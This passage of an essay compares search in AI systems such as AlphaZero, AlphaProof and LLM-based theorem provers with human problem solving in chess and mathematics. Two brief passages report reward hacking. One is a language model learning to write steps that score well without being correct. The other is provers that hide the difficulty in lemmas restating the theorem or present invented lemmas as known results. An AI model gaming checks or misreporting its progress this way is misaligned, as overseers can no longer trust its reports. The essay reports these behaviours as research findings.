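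The first of two problems was the size of the tree. A language model may have 100,000 tokens to choose from at every point, which allows about $10^{5000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, compared with roughly $10^{360}$ games of Go. The researchers limited how far the search could extend each node, but *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes in its account of the project that such a limit can leave the model stuck in a local optimum, an answer that no small change improves.

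DeepSeek's second difficulty was training a value model that could judge a half-finished answer. This model guides every step, so the search is only as good as its estimates.

Building a value model seems to be a more basic difficulty than the size of the tree. Go's tree is also too large to search in full, but AlphaGo's policy let it skip most moves. A language model similarly gives very little probability to nearly all of the $10^{5000}$ texts, since most of them are gibberish. Partial arguments are harder to evaluate than Go positions. A Go position contains everything needed to judge it, and the rules eventually determine who won. A half-finished argument may contain an unnoticed error and still lead to the right answer, so judging it by that answer would reward the error.

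DeepSeek had similar trouble with *process reward models*, which score each step of an argument. It struggled to define what counts as one step and to tell whether a step was correct. Training against such a model also led to *reward hacking*, in which the language model learns to write steps that score well without being right.

What worked was simpler. For each question, the model wrote a group of complete answers, and a fixed rule gave each one a reward, $r_i$, mainly for reaching the correct result. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to

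$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If two answers out of eight are right and earn 1 point each, they score about +1.73 and the six wrong ones about −0.58. The program generates answers, checks them and learns from the result, as AlphaZero does, but there is no tree.

DeepSeek's failure doesn't rule out tree search for text. *DeepSearch* (2025) used tree search to train a reasoning model, with each node a block of 256 tokens. Answers were limited to 16,384 tokens, so the tree was at most 64 levels deep. The paper also tested blocks of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Longer blocks left fewer places to branch and made the search less likely to find a correct solution, and 256 gave the best balance. This is search in the narrow sense, though its steps are rather arbitrary. Unlike a chess move, which is a unit of the game,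 a block of 256 tokens can end in the middle of an equation.

### Tree search with Lean underneath

Lean removes much of the difficulty, because it supplies exact states and rejects invalid steps at once. DeepSeek itself had used tree search successfully in Lean a few months before R1, with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (2024). The model writes a whole proof and Lean checks it. If Lean finds an error, the program cuts the proof off at that point and adds the valid part to a tree, with one node for each tactic. A form of Monte Carlo tree search then chooses a node, and the model writes a new ending from there. Most attempts fail, so rewarding only finished proofs would give the search little guidance, and the program also rewards attempts that reach a goal not yet in the tree.

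BFS-Prover, which ByteDance introduced in 2025, does without a value model. Like GPT-f, it always works on the open goal with the highest score, which is called *best-first search*, but it corrects for GPT-f's original bias toward shallow goals:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L^{\alpha}}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_t$$

Here $L$ is the number of tactics leading to the goal, $p_t$ is the probability of each, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In the earlier example, one goal is behind a single tactic of probability 0.3 and another is behind two tactics of probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. With $\alpha = 0$, their scores are −1.20 and −1.61, so the shallow goal comes first, as in GPT-f. With $\alpha = 1$, the scores are −1.20 and −0.80, so the deeper goal comes first. BFS-Prover also learns from errors that Lean reports, by comparing tactics that led to a proof with tactics that Lean rejected at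 the same goal.

### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year after AlphaProof's silver-medal result, the leading Olympiad systems no longer needed Lean. An advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard in the summer of 2025 (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*). An experimental OpenAI model performed at the same level. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limit, and people graded the proofs.

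Google said that Deep Think explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. That is search in the wide sense. Google's description could fit anything from a few independent drafts to an elaborate tree, so it doesn't show that Deep Think searches in the narrow sense.

According to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*, the strongest formal and informal systems are now typically language models inside an agentic harness, which is software that gives the model tools and organizes its attempts.

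### Four agents and nine Erdős problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues built versions of AlphaProof Nexus with and without an explicit search rule and ran them on the same problems, so their work is the best available comparison between the two senses of search.

The user gives the system a Lean file that states a theorem, with `sorry` where the proof should be, and marks the parts the system may change. The file is called a *sketch* until every `sorry` is gone.

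| Agent | Shares sketches between subagents | Can call AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| A (basic) | no | no |
| B | no | yes |
| C | yes | no |
| D (full) | yes | yes |

**Agent A** is a repair loop run by independent subagents. Each is a copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro that edits the sketch, runs Lean, reads any error message and edits again. If gaps remain at the end of an episode, the subagent adds a comment about what it has learned, and the next episode starts from the annotated sketch.

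Agent B can also send a gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A proof goes directly into the sketch, while the other two results go back to the language model.

Agent C keeps a shared collection of proof sketches and chooses which earlier ones to show a subagent. To choose, it has to compare unfinished proofs, but Lean can only distinguish finished proofs from unfinished ones. So Tsoukalas and colleagues had a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rank the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty. Agent C converts these rankings into Elo ratings, then picks sketches by applying a formula based on AlphaZero's PUCT to the ratings.

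Agent D combines all of this. Agents C and D come close to search in the narrow sense, because they store many unfinished candidates and use an explicit rule to choose among them. The language model then determines what a subagent does to a sketch.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran D on all 353 open Erdős problems then available in Lean, with up to 3,000 episodes for each. It solved nine (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini had translated these into Lean, so the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms of its sequence. ABC Color's *AlphaProof Nexus* (2026) reports that the results appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

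One of the nine problems shows how the parts work together. Let $A$ be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and $B$ the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of a number from $A$ and a number from $B$ have *positive lower density*, meaning that they make up at least some fixed share above zero of the numbers up to $N$ for every large enough $N$.

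The language model's answer was no, and it wrote a plan with four unproved steps. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes but failed on the fourth, which contained the main claim. The model judged this step too large and split it up, adding a lemma that some powers of 3 and 4 are nearly equal and another that the sums have gaps at those sizes. AlphaProof then proved everything left in under three minutes.

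Such gaps come from powers of 3 and 4 that are close together, such as $3^5 = 243$ and $4^4 = 256$. Every number in $A$ is either at most 121 or at least 243, and every number in $B$ is either at most 85 or at least 256, so every sum is either at most 206 or at least 243. The proof repeatedly uses near-coincidences like this one to rule out possible sums.

The agent can search for more than a proof. In a problem about an optimization algorithm, the researchers also let it change the algorithm's schedule of step sizes. It found a new schedule and a proof that the algorithm converges faster than earlier work had shown.

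### What the simplest agent could do

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried all four designs on the nine solved problems. To their surprise, agent A, a language model given error messages from Lean, solved all nine without a tree, shared sketches or AlphaProof.

The more elaborate design, D, was still cheaper on the hardest problems. It cost between a fifth and a half as much as A and B on the problem about base 3 and base 4 and on one about number patterns in colorings. It cost about twice as much as they did on the other problems in the main comparison. Adding AlphaProof alone made little difference to the cost on four of those six problems and saved money on two.

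AlphaProof by itself, in what the paper calls "standalone tree-search mode", solved none of the nine. It apparently ran without the test-time training that helped it at the Olympiad, so it wasn't at full strength. But agent A also solved none when it ran on smaller Gemini models, so the quality of the language model mattered more than the use of tree search.

The comparison covers only the nine problems that D had already solved, so it can't show whether A would have solved any of the 344 that D missed. The costs per problem also exclude the money D spent on those failures, which was needed to find out which problems were within reach.

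The failures also show how hard it is to rate an unfinished proof. In a sample of unsolved problems, the sketches with the highest ratings often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even though the model had been told not to do this. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the model had invented but described as known results. Such a sketch can appear to have only one gap left when it has made no progress toward a proof. DeepSeek's value model had the same difficulty with text.

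Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute agent A's success to Lean's feedback and to rapid improvement in language models. When they planned the project, simple loops had performed poorly on competition problems. They expect agent D's remaining advantage to shrink as models improve.

### Trees of lemmas

Many newer provers keep a tree, but its nodes are lemmas instead of tactics, and a language model makes the decisions that AlphaZero makes with a formula. *LEAP* (June 2026) is part of this move toward agentic frameworks for formal mathematics. *Maestro* (Zhou, 2026) describes the usual method as splitting a hard theorem into easier lemmas, then splitting any lemma that is still too hard to prove.

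Zhou objects to this method because an attempt to prove a lemma can fail for different reasons. The prover may need a hint, the lemma may be false, or the plan that required it may be wrong. A system that can't distinguish these cases may keep splitting lemmas in a hopeless branch until its budget runs out.

When a prover in Maestro fails, it returns the reason to a coordinating model that has access to the whole proof. The coordinating model can then give the prover guidance, correct the lemma, or remove an entire branch and plan it again. With Claude Opus 5, Maestro proved 34 of 48 theorems from recent research papers, compared with 19 for the same model in its ordinary coding agent. Maestro also solved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad.

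Maestro has explicit states and a tree, so it meets the narrow definition except for the rule for choosing branches. PUCT chooses by comparing numbers, so its choice can be calculated by hand. Maestro's coordinator chooses based on an explanation, which makes its choice harder to predict but lets it use information that a visit count leaves out.

AlphaProof Code, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, applies formal proof to software. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026) used it to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, down to the processor's instructions. One agent, with human guidance, writes a formal specification of what the code should do. A team of other agents then writes the proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel verifies it against the approved specification.

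The paper reports that the agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, while *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the figure as "over three million". People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions. Generating proofs and keeping those that pass is search in the wide sense. The name AlphaProof is not evidence that these agents also use AlphaProof's tree of tactics.

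### How AI found the proofs of late 2026

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces the most famous AI proofs, which came in 2026. In May, an OpenAI language model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a month later it released 706 significant results at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

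A language model could produce a result by writing one long chain of reasoning, making thousands of separate attempts, or working inside a harness like AlphaProof Nexus, and the result alone doesn't show which it did. Human analysis of a finished proof doesn't show this either. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have analyzed the AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, but their work explains why the theorem is true rather than how a machine found the argument.

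A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself is public, along with a partial account of its discovery. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. He had not yet published a conventional paper, and Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages.

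The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof. These checks concern only whether the proof is correct. A Lean library contains the argument that worked, and even a proof found by AlphaProof's tree search leaves out the failed branches.

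Alpöge's announcement, excerpted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives more detail about the discovery. He writes that he had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he steered the project toward a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

The proof is based on an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov for a related problem. Stepanov's argument depends on *multiplicity*, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point ($(x-1)^2$ vanishes twice at $x = 1$). Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, the chain should have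 $\sqrt{X}$ links, or a thousand links for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge gives this one example but writes that there were tens of such moments. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

These passages describe mathematical ideas and a division of labor, but not how many approaches Claude tried, whether several copies worked in parallel, or whether any program stored and ranked unfinished attempts. They are compatible with a tree search but provide no evidence of one. Accounts written after a success tend to leave out dead ends, so this one can't show that there were few of them, even though it reads like a short series of inspired choices.

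An earlier result of Claude's fits the narrow sense of search less well. Anthropic reports that someone asked Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis, and that Claude couldn't resolve it at the time but found a different new result about the Riemann zeta function along the way. In a tree search whose only target was the Riemann hypothesis, the whole effort would have counted as a failure. Claude offered to write the result up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the work, and Claude and another staff member formalized it in Lean.

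## Whether people solve problems by searching

The argument that AlphaZero and AlphaProof think like people has three premises:

1. People solve hard problems by searching among possibilities, guided by judgment they have learned.
2. AlphaZero and AlphaProof do the same in the respects that matter.
3. Anything that does this thinks as people do.

Newell and Simon's heuristic search hypothesis is close to the whole argument, because it covers both people and computers. In a more recent psychology paper, *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues suggest from their experiments that "people plan their moves by building decision trees". They also call algorithms like AlphaZero a "promising candidate" for modelling how players learn.

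Only evidence about people can support the first premise. If trying something, checking it and revising counts as search, the premise is hardly in doubt. It is harder to show that people think some way ahead along several options and compare the outcomes.

### Grandmasters thinking aloud

In *Thought and choice in chess*, Adriaan de Groot (1978) analyzed what chess players, including two world champions, said while choosing a move. He ran the experiments between 1938 and 1943, when he was a psychology student in Amsterdam and played international chess. He showed each player an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to choose a move as they would in a tournament, while saying every plan and calculation aloud.

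The players did look ahead. They named candidate moves and followed some of them for several turns. They often came back to a move to follow it further, which de Groot called *progressive deepening*.

De Groot found that chess masters chose better moves than weaker players but, contrary to his expectation, didn't calculate deeper. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that the masters in his study considered about as many possibilities as weaker players, or perhaps fewer. The right moves occurred to the masters, while weaker players spent a lot of time analyzing bad ones.

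Even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations before choosing a move. With 35 legal moves at each turn, there are 1,225 ways to play just the next two turns, so someone who examines 100 continuations has left out most of them by the second turn.

Psychologists later repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, but the results supported his overall conclusions.

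These counts include only what players noticed and put into words. If a player dismissed a move in a fraction of a second, it won't appear in the transcript. Chase and Simon thought a master's perception of the board was too fast for anyone to describe accurately, so they looked for another way to study it.

### What a master sees in five seconds

Chase and Simon tested a chess master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it from memory on an empty board. The first set of positions came from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board. Some came partway through an exchange of pieces, which the master found confusing, so Chase and Simon added a second set without such positions.

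| Player | Pieces correct, first set | Pieces correct, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 62% | 81% |
| Club player | 34% | 49% |
| Beginner | 18% | 33% |

When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master didn't simply have a better memory. He recognized four of the nine positions in the second set but recalled those hardly better than the others (83% against 79%), so he wasn't just remembering famous games either.

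Their explanation is that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, called *chunks*. If short-term memory holds about five chunks and a master can remember 20 or more pieces, each chunk must contain four or five pieces. The usual estimate is that masters have learned about 50,000 of these chunks.

In later experiments, strong players still recalled random positions slightly better than weaker players did. Mirroring a position also made it harder to recall, which suggests that a chunk includes the particular squares the pieces occupy as well as their arrangement.

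Remembering a position is different from choosing a move, and the original experiment had only one master. But chunks could also explain why good moves occur to masters so quickly, if each familiar pattern brings to mind the moves that usually work there. Chase and Simon thought masters still needed to search, and wrote in another paper from 1973 that a master choosing a move is "engaged in a forward search", guided by the chunks.

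If strong players find most of their good moves by recognizing patterns, they should still play well when they have little time to search. When Garry Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once, researchers judged that the quality of his play fell only slightly. Critics have questioned such comparisons, partly because a similar study of speed chess relied on two grandmasters' subjective ratings of the moves.

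People also seem to search without the complete states that a program stores. De Groot describes a survey of blindfold chess players by the psychologist Alfred Binet, published in 1894. Binet concluded that the players generally have a rough idea of the position rather than a full picture of the board, and keep reconstructing the details as they need them.

### Planning depth in a simpler game

Van Opheusden and colleagues instead fitted a computer model of search to people's moves and used it to estimate how far ahead each person had looked. Chess is too complicated for this, so they used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ unfinished positions.

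The model works like a small chess program that makes human-like mistakes. It scores a position by counting features, such as pieces lined up in a row, and giving each a weight. It then repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, worth 2.3 and 1.8. The model scores three White replies to the first move, which leave Black with 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would pick the reply that leaves Black with 0.3, so the value of Black's first move falls to 0.3, and the model extends the second move next. It also discards moves with low scores, adds random errors to its evaluations, and sometimes leaves out a feature, as an inattentive player might.

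The researchers fitted the model separately to each of 40 players. It predicted 40.8% of moves that they had held back from the fitting, and it needed the tree search to predict people's choices well. It also made predictions about things other than moves:

- **Thinking time.** The amount of searching the model did before its choice settled had a correlation of 0.35 with how long people took.
- **Eye movements.** In a separate experiment with ten players, the squares that the model examined had a correlation of 0.54 with the squares where people looked.

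Thirty observers who knew the game tried to tell the model's play from human play, and were right only 55.4% of the time.

The correlations are modest. The square of the first is about 0.12, so the model accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in thinking time. Still, it is easier to explain why a search model predicts both thinking time and eye movements if people are doing something similar.

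To study learning, the researchers had 30 people play five sessions each. The players gained about 90 Elo points on average. By the model's estimate, planning further ahead added 36 points and overlooking fewer features added 46, while slightly worse feature weights subtracted about 7. These estimates don't add up exactly to the total. Planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. It also grew among 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a phone app.

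The estimated depth was between four and six moves, more than players reported or earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against taking this estimate too literally. The model plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones much more loosely. It also often keeps searching after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop. A version that stops earlier gives lower depths, but they still increase with practice, so the increase is more trustworthy than the depth estimate itself.

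The result on thinking time fits less well. When players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, their estimated depth rose with the time allowed, but they didn't play any better. In the model, players with more time also overlooked more features, which canceled the benefit. That is possible, but the result would be the same if the model's "depth" partly measured something other than useful planning.

These findings may differ from de Groot's because his players had years of experience, whereas these people were learning a new game with a few simple features. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead. The study suggests that the two are hard to separate. Better players were also better at remembering the features that the model uses to evaluate positions. If they recognize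 those features faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and so search deeper. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect learned knowledge to matter more in chess, where many important features aren't obvious.

### Seeing what matters before counting out moves

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized AI research from the 1960s onward, thought that accounts of human problem solving as search missed the most important step. Suppose a chess player notices that an enemy rook is undefended, then works out several ways to attack it. Working out the attacks looks like search, but the player had already seen that the rook was what mattered in the position, apparently without checking every piece in turn. Dreyfus argued that experts rely on this ability and that the programs of the time had nothing like it.

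This was a good objection to programs that chose moves by handwritten rules. A learned policy comes much closer to what Dreyfus described, because it can single out good moves before it counts anything out. AlphaZero's network uses features it learned itself to rate the legal moves before the search examines them, and the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues played at grandmaster level against people almost entirely without search.

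However, this reply makes search look less central to human skill. If an expert's first impression is usually right, the expert may search mostly to check a move they already want to play.

The reply also works best for board games. AlphaZero's network only has to choose among the legal moves in a position that its input describes completely. In everyday life, people first have to work out for themselves which facts are relevant and what they could do about them. Dreyfus was especially concerned with such situations, and playing chess well doesn't show that a program could cope with them.

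### Fast and slow thinking

Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized a similar division between fast thinking, which is automatic and takes little effort, like recognizing a face, and slow thinking, which is deliberate and tiring. Anthony and colleagues borrowed the phrase for the title of their paper on Hex, in which the network's immediate choice of a move corresponds to fast thinking and the tree search to slow thinking.

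AlphaZero most resembles people in how it learns. Chase and Simon wrote that after years of practice, a chess master uses "fast, unconscious perceptual processing" to do what once took slow, conscious reasoning. Similarly, AlphaZero's network learns to immediately propose moves that previously took a search to find.

But slow thinking often involves no search. Multiplying 17 by 24 in one's head is slow and takes effort, yet most people follow a fixed procedure without comparing alternatives. Search also depends on fast thinking, because a player who looks three moves ahead judges each imagined position more or less at a glance. Evidence that people have a slow way of thinking therefore does not show that they search.

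One can switch off AlphaZero's search and leave the network running, so the boundary between them is much clearer than the one between Kahneman's two "systems" of thought. Kahneman presented those systems as convenient fictions, not as separate parts of the brain.

### How mathematicians avoid large searches

Timothy Gowers, who helped grade AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions, has spent years studying how people find proofs. Mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs, and Gowers observes in *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project* that they seem to do so with very little backtracking. Their success is surprising because no algorithm can determine for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. If P ≠ NP (roughly, if some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient method for finding them), there is not even an efficient general method for determining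 whether a statement has a proof within a set length.

Part of his explanation is that mathematicians consider only a tiny, non-arbitrary fraction of all possible statements, and that the proofs they find have far more structure than the formal rules require. He still describes the process as a search, though, and asks how people prune the search tree so severely.

One way to avoid trial and error is to leave an object unspecified until the proof shows what it has to be, like the shared `?m` in a Lean proof. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) includes this among eight ways of finding an example. Suppose one needs a positive number $d$ such that $3x$ is within 0.01 of 6 whenever $x$ is within $d$ of 2. A mathematician leaves $d$ unspecified, rather than trying one value after another as a blind search would, and notices that $3x$ is always three times as far from 6 as $x$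 is from 2. So $3d$ can be at most 0.01, and $d = 0.003$ works.

Another method is to make a guess, find out why it fails, and use the reason to make a better guess. This is search in the wide sense, but each failure rules out much more than one candidate. Gowers thinks such methods require a good "nose" for whether an approach is making progress, and he calls the human ability to prune the search "mysterious".

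People also change the problem. In Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, there is an example from when he was about 11 and trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for any power above the second, two positive whole numbers raised to that power never add up to another. He started with cubes, then simplified further and tried to show that the difference between two successive cubes is never a cube. To look for a pattern, he wrote down the differences, and eventually the differences between those:

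| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of the differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Next differences | 6, 6 |

He discovered that for $n$th powers, this process always ends in a row of $n!$, which for cubes is $3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$. He warns that after half a century, the story is partly a reconstruction. The pattern didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials when he studied them later. This is hard to describe as a search through possible steps in one proof, because he kept changing the question and ended up answering a different one.

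Gowers announced his project in 2022, with funding from the Astera Institute for a small group in Cambridge. The group is trying to understand how people find proofs, in enough detail to program a computer to do the same. It wants its programs to avoid any search that a human mathematician wouldn't need. The project page, CCIMI's *Human oriented automatic theorem proving*, argues that large searches don't scale because one can't combine many of them. If a proof needs three ideas that depend on each other, and finding each one means trying 1,000 options, there are a billion combinations to try.

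An earlier program by Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) wrote its proofs much as a person would. To do this, it used a more restricted set of methods than other provers, and it solved no problems that they couldn't. The group has since been building a collection of *motivated proofs*, which record where each idea came from. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Databases of Structured Motivated Proofs* describes the plan to turn typical "proof-discovery moves" into Lean tactics, so that computers can use the collection too.

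Gowers relies mainly on his own experience and on close study of particular proofs, and has no counts like de Groot's. His argument may also make mathematicians look more efficient than they are. Published proofs leave out dead ends, and many people may work on a problem for decades before one of them solves it. Mathematicians as a group may therefore backtrack much more than any successful proof suggests.

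By September 2026, language models were proving interesting theorems without the insights Gowers's group had been looking for. Gowers wrote that this removed one of the main motivations for the work, and that the group had to accept the "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge. But a machine's success at proving theorems in its own way doesn't explain how people prove them, and Gowers still considers that question worth studying.

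## Whether these systems think as people do

The second premise was that AlphaZero and AlphaProof solve problems as people do, in the respects that matter. AlphaZero broadly resembles people in that it searches selectively and learns from its searches, but the resemblance could be shallow. One test is whether its network uses the same concepts to represent chess as people do.

### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

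In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes, the same kind of small model that Jenner and colleagues used on Leela, to look for human chess concepts in the network. They defined a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. For example, "has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, and "mobility" gives a score. They took many concepts from Stockfish 8's handcrafted scoring formula and wrote another 116 themselves.

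After each of its 20 main layers, AlphaZero's network holds 16,384 activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training penalizes the probe for using many activations, so it can only pick up what the network has already made easy to read. A more powerful probe might work out the concept for itself. McGrath and colleagues tested each probe on positions from human games that it hadn't trained on. For concepts with a range of values, they scored it by

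$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c-\hat c)^2}{\sum (c-\bar c)^2}$$

where $c$ is the concept's true value, $\hat c$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

The $r^2$ of the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation was very low early in training, but later in training it exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onward. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move and did better at later layers, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. Some probes failed, including one for the number of pawns on the same color of square as a bishop.

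The network also learned the concepts in an order familiar to chess players. Early in training, its value estimates depended mostly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run followed much the same order. However, AlphaZero's opening play did not simply repeat the history of human openings.

As McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, a probe shows only a correlation. The network might represent something that usually accompanies king safety rather than king safety itself. Even if it does represent king safety, this might reveal more about chess than about thinking, because any player who ignores king safety will lose, whether human or machine. Sharks and dolphins similarly have the same general shape because both have to move through water. Still, AlphaZero trained without human games, so it can't have copied these concepts from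 people.

Some of the mismatches come from the way each program searches. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The formula can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search plays them out before applying it. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network must account for them.

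### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

AlphaZero might also have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

The researchers represented each concept as a direction in the network's activations. They searched for directions that used as few activations as possible and helped explain a whole plan rather than a single move. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if another AI system could learn it from examples.

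The researchers also checked the method on known concepts by pushing the network's activations in the direction of a concept. The network then got better at puzzles that required that concept. Unlike a probe, this test shows that the direction affects the choice of move.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the new concepts, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

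| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 46%. The study was small and had no comparison group, so easier puzzles in the last round could explain part of the gain.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. In AlphaZero's line, the bishop goes to g5 first, Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. This seemingly wasted move leaves Black's king weaker, because the pawn is now on h6. In one line of AlphaZero's analysis, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the analysis.

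One grandmaster did not learn another concept, valuing space over material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected it in a later one.

Schut and colleagues suggest that people rely more on general principles, such as getting the king to safety early, while AlphaZero drops them more readily when the position allows it. People also choose moves that will be hard for a human opponent to answer, and simplify when they are ahead to reduce the risk of a mistake. AlphaZero trained against itself and got no reward for winning quickly, so its training did little to encourage either habit. These are differences of style and purpose, and strong human players differ in style too. Grandmasters could pick up some of AlphaZero's ideas from a dozen examples, which suggests that its chess isn't completely alien.

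### How much search and practice it takes

AlphaZero searches far more than human players do. The grandmasters de Groot studied seldom considered more than 100 continuations before choosing a move, while AlphaZero searches 60,000 positions per second.

The difference in search between programs and people may matter less than it seems, because the amount a program searches can be adjusted. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network that used almost no search and still played at grandmaster level against people. If a program can play that well while examining fewer positions than a person does, its usual search speed isn't what separates it from people.

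The amount of practice is a clearer difference. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games, while AlphaZero's chess training took 44 million, about 240 times as many. This comparison favors people, because they can learn centuries of chess theory from books and teachers, but that ability is itself a large difference from AlphaZero, which had to discover everything for itself.

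### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

Programs like AlphaZero can make mistakes at Go that no competent person would, which suggests that they don't understand the game as people do. If they did, one would expect them to make human mistakes, only fewer of them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated such mistakes in KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which searches and learns much as AlphaZero does.

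Researchers trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore learned to exploit KataGo rather than to play well in general. Its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

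| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Yet it loses to the attacker, which loses to amateurs. This is the rock-paper-scissors pattern that Jones warned about.

People can copy the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

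AlphaZero isn't available for such tests, but Wang and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a private replica. The attack won 90% of games against the network alone and 65% when the replica ran 800 simulations per move.

### Why more search and later defences did not fix it

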